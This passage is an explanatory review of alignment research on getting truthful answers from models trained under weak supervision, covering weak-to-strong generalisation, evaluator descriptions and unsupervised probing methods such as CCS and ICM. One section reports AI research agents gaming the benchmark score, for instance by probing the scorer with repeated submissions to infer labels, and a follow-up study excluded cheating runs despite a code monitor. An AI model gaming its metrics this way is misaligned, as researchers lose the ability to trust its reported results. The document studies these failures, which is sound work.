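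Training on mathematics improved conversation, but far less than training on conversation did. More checkable data didn't close the gap. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Training on conversation, however, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself capture some aspects of correctness.

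The conversation score is how often another language model prefers the response to a rival one. In Christiano's grid, it measures plausibility rather than accuracy. A well-written false answer could win, so the improvement from 4.3% to 61.2% is weak evidence that the answers became more accurate.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, used a stricter measure of correctness. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of new facts, then rewarded it for reasoning correctly about the first set, for example by combining "dogs are mammals" with "mammals are warm-blooded". The model became about as good at reasoning about the second set as the first, although only the first had been used for rewards. It remained poor at recalling a fact in reverse, such as naming an invented celebrity from a description, partly because it was unreliable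 at checking its own factual answers. The experiment shows that training can teach a general skill of using stored knowledge. It doesn't test honesty, because the model had no incentive to give a false answer.

### What an answer key can test

"Hard to verify" often means only that a simple program can't mark the answer. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses the phrase in this sense for the two of its six test sets that a program can't mark. An expert might still mark those two without much trouble. Sun and colleagues offered the Millennium Prize Problems as examples of hard tasks without labels, but those too are easier to check than to solve. Lean could verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, without an evaluator trained on easier problems.

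A benchmark with an answer key can show that a method fails. If a model gives wrong answers after training on easy questions but right ones after a little training on hard questions, the easy training probably didn't draw out knowledge the model already had. A success is harder to interpret, because an answer key written by experts can expose a model that imitates ordinary people but not one that imitates experts. In the 1970s such a key might have marked "infection" as the wrong cause of stomach ulcers, so a model that gave the correct answer would have scored lower than one that repeated the textbook answer. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to unsolved scientific questions, which people can't yet label reliably with any amount of effort. Proxy tasks for AI research have the same limitation.

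Answer keys that come from events are more useful, because they don't depend on what experts believed. Researchers could train a model on questions that people can answer today, record its forecasts, and later check the ones that disagreed with the experts. If those forecasts were usually right, the model was doing more than imitating the experts. But this method can't test questions that events never settle, such as whether another antibiotic would have saved a patient who died.

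## Strong models trained by weaker supervisors

Correct labels for easy questions don't always help with hard ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained language models on the solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models got better at puzzles on average, but no better at the hardest ones. Supervisors could instead label the hard questions, accept that some labels will be wrong, and hope the trained model makes fewer mistakes than they do. Researchers call this outcome weak-to-strong generalisation.

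A strong model can become more accurate than the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data, even though training rewards it for matching those labels and a model that matched every label would repeat every mistake. A capable model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task people have in mind, and a few wrong ones might not matter much.

### A small model as the teacher

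Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model to stand in for the people.

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of examples.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

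Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small teacher model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0%.

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. For the language tasks, the team turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to name the best first move in a puzzle, and the reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

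| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess | Near 0% with the smallest teachers, above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of teachers of increasing size |
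| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. But the gains were smallest in reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

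No remedy worked in every setting. The chain of teachers helped in chess because PGR there was high across small gaps and low across large ones. It brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the team first trained the student to predict the conversations word by word, including the replies people had ranked worst, without showing it the rankings. This was meant to make the quality of a reply more salient, or more strongly represented in the model, before training on the weak labels.

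### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training scores the student only on how closely it matches the weak labels. The confidence loss adds a term that rewards it for being sure of its own answer:

$$L(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for probabilities that differ from a target. f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and f_w(x) is the teacher's. f̂_t(x) is f(x) rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The formula amounts to training the student on a blend of the teacher's label and the student's own rounded answer.

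Suppose the student gives a statement an 80% chance of being true and the teacher gives it 30%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 30%. With α = 0.75, the value Burns and colleagues used for their largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student stays near 80%. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns the task from the labels before its own predictions count for much.

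The team chose the threshold so that half of the answers in each batch counted as yes. That works for balanced yes-or-no questions, but it requires knowing how common true answers are, and it doesn't extend easily to open-ended tasks. When student and teacher were close in size, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The added term reinforces whichever answer the student already leans towards, whether or not it is true. This helps if the student is usually right. If the student leaned towards what a person would say, the term would make it more confident in that answer instead.

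### Which mistakes the student copies

Students in the OpenAI experiments agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks with plenty of data, where the student corrects labels early on but can then get worse with too much training. The bounds in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also favour limited training, and show that the teacher itself must generalise well.

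The kind of errors in the weak labels matters as much as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels with the same error rate. When they flipped labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because it couldn't predict the flips and learned the underlying task instead. It hardly improved on the teacher when it could easily reproduce the teacher's errors. This agrees with the argument from the vault example that predictable label errors favour a human simulator.

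They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding the teacher's opinion to every question and asking what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

That extreme case may be closer to the real problem than the main experiments are. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors, but those students had not been trained to predict small language models. Models that learn from human writing get a great deal of practice at predicting people. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than their students imitated a small model's, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

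### When a student must beat its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student has to improve. Measure errors as average squared differences, and call the difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels the misfit. Then

$$\text{error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{error}_{\text{teacher}} - \text{misfit}$$

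The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly and that, with unlimited data, it finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels. The predictors it chooses from must also form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. The set is convex if training adjusts only a model's last linear layer, but not in general if it adjusts the whole network.

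Suppose two patients will each stay in hospital for 4 days. A teacher model predicts 7 days for one and 3 for the other, because their notes are in different typefaces. The student ignores typefaces, so it must give both patients the same number, and the closest fit to the teacher's labels is 5 days each. The teacher's error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, the misfit is (4 + 4)/2 = 4, and the student's error is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student has dropped the part of the error that it couldn't represent and kept the rest, which comes from the teacher overestimating by a day on average. If the teacher had predicted 5 days for both patients, the student would have copied it perfectly and been no more accurate.

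In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain was close to the misfit. But a large misfit indicates a large gain only if the student can represent the truth. Suppose the different typefaces came from different wards, and the patients will actually stay for 7 and 3 days. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same as before, but now the teacher is perfect and the student's error is 4. When the assumptions hold only approximately, the inequality includes an error term ε, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that the student is guaranteed to outperform the teacher only if the misfit is larger than ε.

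Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that no amount of unlabelled data can settle whether a student has lower error than its teacher. They construct two worlds with the same teacher, inputs, weak labels and trained student. The student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's in one world and 3 lower in the other. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the ambiguity, but none are available for questions humans cannot check. If a student disagrees with its human supervisors on such a question, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

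### Knowledge the student already had

Burns and colleagues also worried that many of their tasks resemble material in the student's pretraining text, such as simple science questions and answers from online forums. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly labelled examples in a prompt as after full training, so the knowledge was easy to elicit. Knowledge beyond that of any human writer would not appear in the pretraining text and might be harder to elicit.

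"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested knowledge that didn't come from human answers by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a model that had learned from pictures without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the student 64.2%. The same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, so AlexNet's supervision recovered about 42% of the performance gap (the PGR). This shows that a student can surpass its teacher without having seen the task's labels in pretraining. But the categories were things people recognise in photographs, and a model that sorts pictures well has probably separated most of them already.

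In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved a version of this for a simple two-layer network. They assume that pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a region of s dimensions without identifying it. Training on weak labels then identifies the feature in a number of steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the input's dimension. The proof requires a teacher that has already learned the feature well, and it doesn't show that the student will represent the feature more accurately than the teacher does. The result explains how poor supervision could draw out knowledge, but not how a student could avoid copying the error of a teacher that has learned the wrong concept.

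Training on weak labels also made correct answers easier to read from inside the student model, even though those labels contained errors. Burns and colleagues tested this on several language tasks using linear probes, though they needed correct labels to fit them. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original student and 78% after it had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on correct labels.

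PGR can make a method look better than it is when the student already knew a lot, because it measures improvement from the teacher's accuracy instead of the student's accuracy before training. In one of the tests on general knowledge and science questions in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher scored 43.1%, the student scored 73.8% before any training and 74.7% after training on weak labels, and the ceiling was 81.2%. That is a PGR of 83%, but the student would have had a PGR of 81% with no weak labels at all. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure from the untrained student's score instead, which gives 12%. In the OpenAI chess experiments, some students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same models without that training.

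The method in *Trust Functions* raised the 12% to 96% by training a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether a given label is right, then keeping only the labels it rates as most trustworthy. On these questions, the results were statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five of eight teacher-student pairs, and better in one. However, the network must be trained on questions with known answers. It transferred well to other questions in the same format, but less well when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. It is unknown whether the network would recognise a bad label on a question beyond all human experts, since its training examples would include no such questions.

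### AI agents that search for better methods

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can try to raise it by trial and error. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try this. The teacher model had half a billion parameters, the student had four billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

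The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. In one of their better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, the untrained student compares each pair of replies under several wordings and in both orders. The method uses the student's preferences and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the correction with the trained student's predictions.

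Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested the two strongest methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, about twice the human result. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were poor there. Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the improvement was only half a percentage point, within the noise. The untrained model's preferences had been too weak to correct many labels, although the researchers suspected they could have elicited those preferences better.

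The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Because agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, they could also change a single answer, see whether the PGR went up, and infer the correct label. The researchers had not predicted any of these methods, but Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

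Testing on different data didn't reliably expose the shortcuts. Wen and colleagues found that methods which exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder questions they had set aside for testing. So they ran the main search on chat preferences, where shortcuts were harder to find, and they recommend trying any discovered method on entirely new datasets.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set stricter rules. Its agents tried to reduce measurable faults such as deception and sycophancy instead of raising PGR. The agents never saw the test questions, a monitor read their code before it ran, and the results were checked on a hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues still had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. They distinguish faults such as deception and sycophancy, which have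 benchmarks, from problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which are hard to supervise.

A PGR of 0.97 is a strong result for a problem with known answers, and the agents constantly checked their work against those answers. Developers could still find a method using questions with known answers, then apply it to questions without them. But when the runner-up method was applied to new tasks, it achieved a PGR of 0.75 on one and made performance worse on another. The researchers could tell that it had worked on one and failed on the other only because they had the answers to both.

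### Describing the evaluator

In the experiment that stated the teacher's opinion in every question, students mostly learned to repeat that opinion. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, targets systematic errors of this sort. Developers keep the flawed feedback but add to each training prompt an accurate description of the evaluator who gave it. After training, they describe an ideal evaluator in the prompt instead, and hope the model fits its answers to that description too.

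In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and endorsing it also earned 1 on average across the evaluators. Without a description, training therefore did not favour honesty over flattery on wrong answers. Before training, the model wrongly agreed in 47.4% of cases. Only half the proposed answers were wrong, so it was already endorsing nearly all the wrong ones. Training without descriptions left that rate about the same.

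Accurate descriptions raised the share of correct verdicts from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffled descriptions, which no longer matched the rewards, did no better than training without descriptions, so extra text in the prompt doesn't explain the gain. But the model may not have needed a concept of an ideal evaluator. The prompts gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which never fell below 33% in training, so a model that had learned to be more honest at lower percentages only had to extend that pattern to 0%. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at 17%, so their selection used some information from outside the training range.

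A second experiment, on political writing, is closer to the intended use because all the feedback was biased. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses labelled with one of four editorial slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Under a progressive label, responses to progressive requests were well argued and responses to conservative requests were weak. Under a conservative label, the pattern was reversed. The test prompts described an evaluator who treats all political views with equal rigour, and another language model judged whether the trained model served both sides equally well.

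| Training | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| None | 82.0% |
| Biased responses, no labels | 49.8% |
| Biased responses, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Biased responses, correct labels | 64.8% |

The labels restored just under half of the even-handedness lost through the biased training. The untrained model was still the most even-handed, although it refused more requests than any of the trained ones (8.7%, against 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels). The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the training responses came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so some of the gain may come from the judge favouring responses that resemble a related model's. An even-handed response can also be false, and the experiment didn't measure whether the responses were true.

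*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* considers two objections. The first is that the descriptions might be inaccurate, in which case the model could learn their errors too. The paper argues that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback, and that an improvement is worth having even if it doesn't fully solve the problem. The second objection, which is close to ARC's objection to such proposals, is that a model might discount a description of an evaluator who plainly doesn't exist. The paper tentatively predicts that models will take even hypothetical evaluators fairly seriously, because the description still gives them information about how to behave.

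People can describe only the faults they know about. The doctors of the 1970s who blamed stomach ulcers on stress could have labelled their own diagnoses as hasty or overconfident, but not as wrong about bacteria. They would have had to rely on the model to infer what a doctor with no faults would say from the faults they had labelled.

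## Finding true answers by consistency, without labels

The training methods described so far all need something from people, such as correct labels for easy questions, flawed labels for hard ones or a description of the flaws. Unsupervised elicitation tries to get true answers from a model without labels. It relies on true answers being consistent with each other. For example, if "cats are mammals" is true, "cats are not mammals" must be false. Researchers can search a model for a property that follows this rule without knowing the answers. But false beliefs can also be consistent with each other, and properties unrelated to truth can follow the same rule.

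### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions.

1. Researchers write out each question twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, and exactly one of the two is true.
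2. A language model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each.
3. From the activations for each "Yes" text they subtract the average over all "Yes" texts, and they do the same for the "No" texts. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word. This normalisation should remove it, so that the difference in truth stands out.
4. They train a linear probe that turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

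$$\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term encourages confidence by being small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Always answering 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25. The method then answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

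Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss at 0.05, so the loss can't be used to tell a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which uses a little information from the correct answers. They also described how the two could, in principle, be told apart without labels.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, common sense and reading comprehension. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews did about as well on the other tasks, which suggests that it had found something more general than the tone of a review.

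Burns and colleagues also put questions with wrong answers before the real question, to test whether the probe would still work when the model's own answers got worse. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The extra text may have hurt UnifiedQA only because it was unusual, since the model behaved much the same when the added answers were correct. The drop is therefore not clear evidence that the model represented the right answer but gave a different one. The team did not test models that were actively lying.

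The paper contains an early hint about why CCS works. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data varies most. It doesn't use the consistency rule, yet it reached 70.1% accuracy when applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature, one that the models represent strongly. It also meant that the consistency rule added only about one percentage point.

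### Many things are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that contain a comma, and the reverse for questions that don't. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, so the probe would score as well as a perfect probe for truth. A second theorem extends the problem to imperfect probes. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p on any chosen questions reverses those answers but doesn't change the loss, provided the loss formula is first slightly corrected to make it symmetrical.

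People's beliefs are also consistent. A doctor in the 1970s who was sure that stress causes ulcers was equally sure that "stress does not cause ulcers" was false. The human simulator from the vault example therefore also has zero loss.

The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might never find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews, and the task was to tell whether each review was positive. They added "Banana" to the end of the text for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. CCS, PCA and a simple clustering method had all done well on the original reviews, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, identified the added word with 100%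 accuracy.

A reader was puzzled because both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss. The explanation in the discussion of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues is that the probe detected a combination of the added word and the answer. It scored "positive" as true when the text ended in "Banana" and "negative" as true when it ended in "Shed". This satisfies the consistency rule perfectly, but the final answer depends only on the added word.

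Farquhar and colleagues also tested an opinion, which is a more natural distraction than the word "Banana". They told the model that Alice was an expert whom everyone copied, then added at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when they stated her opinion several times. They acknowledge that they don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's supposed beliefs or only detected which of the words "positive" and "negative" appeared twice.

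Another experiment left Alice's view of each text unstated, but included examples showing that she disliked capitalism and gave the wrong answer whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, although they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly kept giving the right answer here.

Leaving out distractions doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody still has to choose the prompt's wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. If a probe had found the knowledge encoded in the model, such an instruction shouldn't matter. On questions that people can't check, nobody could tell which wording gave the most accurate answers.

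### Whose beliefs?

Burns had hoped that the method would eventually recover beliefs no human holds. In a post written soon after the CCS paper (2022), Burns argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones for this purpose. Burns allowed for other features that look like truth, but argued that if there are only a few, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge.

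Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model represents only a few consistent sets of beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each of these sets of beliefs is consistent, and stricter consistency rules would not exclude them. The beliefs also don't have to be human. A very capable AI might represent another AI that is nearly identical to itself but wrong on the point in question, because imagining itself to be wrong is a useful way to reason.

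The team was more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help with alignment, and 70% confident that consistency methods in general would not. Its evidence for the wider claim is weaker. When the researchers tried to use CCS to find the mistaken beliefs of political groups, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Possible reasons they gave include a bug and a model too weak to detect the pattern. They would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters it simulates.

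*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) argues that CCS in effect looks for directions in which the two halves of a pair are unusually consistent relative to the overall variation in the data. It replaces training a probe with solving an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation in linear algebra. This makes it clearer what the search finds, but a direction can be consistent in this way without having anything to do with truth.

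### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across a whole dataset instead of within pairs. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has a pretrained model label the data itself and then trains it on those labels. The labels should follow a single rule that the model already understands, so that it could guess any one of them from the rest. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability, and for a set D of examples x with labels y they measure it as

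$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)$$

where P_θ is the pretrained model's probability. Suppose there are two arithmetic problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. If somebody labels the four solutions correctly and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the total is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. Arbitrary labels that the model can only guess at 0.5 each give −2.77. But if every solution has the label "true", the pattern is even easier to continue. With probabilities of 0.95, the total is −0.21, which beats the correct labels.

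ICM therefore adds simple rules of logic. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B then B isn't better than A. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

where I(D) counts contradictions. In the example, labelling everything "true" contradicts the rule once for each problem. The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so I(D) = 4. With α = 50, the team's usual starting value, the score is about −14, compared with −21 for the correct labels, and the wrong labels still win. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone did leave many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

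1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two examples and keep the one that scores best.
4. Accept the new labels if the score goes up. If it goes down by Δ, accept them with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on, so that early mistakes don't trap it.

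The search can change earlier labels. It did only moderately worse when all the starting labels were wrong. The table gives the percentage of test examples that Llama models classified correctly. The models had 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the other two.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on labels from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification: is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
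| TruthfulQA: is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca: which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label for each pair) |

On Alpaca, the "correct" answer is the majority verdict of four people, so a perfect human simulator would score 100%. The result therefore shows that ICM predicted what people would prefer better than training on individual people's labels did.

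A fourth task is better evidence that the method can go beyond its human supervisors. The model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and the correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Hired annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM was right 79.7% of the time, which it couldn't have achieved by imitating the annotators, and which was close to the 80.5% achieved using correct labels.

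Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. They labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a version of ICM that can handle long texts, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores show how highly another reward model, made from Claude 4 Opus, rated the replies, not whether the replies were true.

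### When coherence fails

ICM can't find a rule that the model has no reason to apply. To show this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had ICM label which poem in each pair was better. Its labels matched this person's preferences no better than chance. The model doesn't judge poems by whether they mention the sun, and the unlabelled poems contained no information about this person's taste.

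This failure is harmless in one respect, since nobody would expect a model to guess a private preference. It is worse when the data contain a rule that is easier for the model to follow than the truth. For example, labels that match a popular misconception can predict one another as well as true labels do. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM and similar methods as a search for the behaviour that is most probable as a whole under a pretrained model, and proves that this improves a model when its prior is a good approximation to the process that generates the data. The pretrained model's prior thus has the same role as the human prior in imitative generalisation. If the model's prior favours a shared mistake, making the answers more coherent may strengthen that mistake.

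Mutual predictability may also contribute less to the benchmark scores than it seems to. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested some of ICM's components separately. In one, the model labels examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt. Another removes contradictions from the model's first guesses and trains on the result. This second component alone nearly matched training on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labelled example did almost as well as a prompt full of correctly labelled ones. The models evidently needed very little help with these tasks, so the team did not consider matching correct labels a very demanding test.

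A more specific problem with TruthfulQA is that the consistency rule required answers with the same correct label to get the same label, which revealed some information about the correct labels. For example, one question is about the largest European city that doesn't host a national government. If several of the proposed answers are false, the rule groups them together, so a model that recognises one as obviously wrong also gets the others right without having to judge them separately. This may account for some of the 90.9%.

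Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers. Larger training sets raised accuracy by about ten percentage points for models trained on correct labels, but helped the simple unsupervised methods less, and mostly not at all. The researchers didn't test ICM itself on the larger sets.

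### The 2026 stress tests

Most of these benchmarks had three convenient properties. Truth was the most salient feature, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer that the model could give. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets without these properties. They assumed that developers have unlabelled examples of the hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a pretrained model, but don't know what distracting features the data contain or how many of the examples are true.

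| Method | Labels | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | Asks the model whether the claim is true |
| Random few-shot | None | Adds examples with random labels to the prompt |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | None | Adds examples that the model has labelled itself, over several rounds |
| CCS and PCA | None | Fit a probe to contrast pairs, as described above |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy questions | Fits a probe to simple comparisons, such as which of two numbers is larger |
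| CCS with easy labels | Easy questions | Trains one probe on the CCS loss for the hard task and on correct labels for the easy one |
| Consensus ensemble | None | Combines up to 256 probes, reversing any that disagree with the majority so far |
| Easy-weighted ensemble | Easy questions | Combines up to 256 probes, giving more weight to those that do well on easy questions |

Bootstrapping replaced ICM because it had produced labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. The last three methods were new in this setting and reflect two hopes. The first is that truth will be among the few most salient features, even if it isn't the top one, so combining many probes may capture it. The second is that easy labels can rule out the distractions that would mislead an unsupervised search. For comparison, the team also used the correct labels for the hard task in some prompts and probes.

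### Features more salient than truth

The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem, and the model had to pick the correct one. The researchers then added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with that solution's answer, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation lowered it by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends on how salient the feature is to the model. The results fit this explanation, but they inferred salience from the drop and didn't measure it separately.

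Two other datasets contained natural distractions. One of them, LIAR, contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that matched political leaning better.

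The third dataset was comments on news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method gave answers that matched the labels for toxicity about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapping avoided this. The PCA ensembles, which had handled the political statements, failed here. A developer with no labels wouldn't know whether to trust bootstrapping or the PCA ensembles.

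Learning from correct labels does not protect the easy-to-hard probe from such distractions, because its training data, comparisons of numbers, contain no professor's opinion for it to learn to ignore. Adding other easy datasets to its training gave similar results in preliminary tests. The team also tried the remedy proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. With the professor's opinion in the prompt, it gave no appreciable improvement over the original normalisation.

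### Rare cases

People might want to use unsupervised elicitation to find the few harmful actions among many harmless ones, but CCS has a theoretical weakness on such unbalanced data. In the extreme case where every claim in the training set is false, every text that ends in "Yes" is false and every text that ends in "No" is true. CCS subtracts each group's average to remove the effect of the last word, which should also remove the information about truth.

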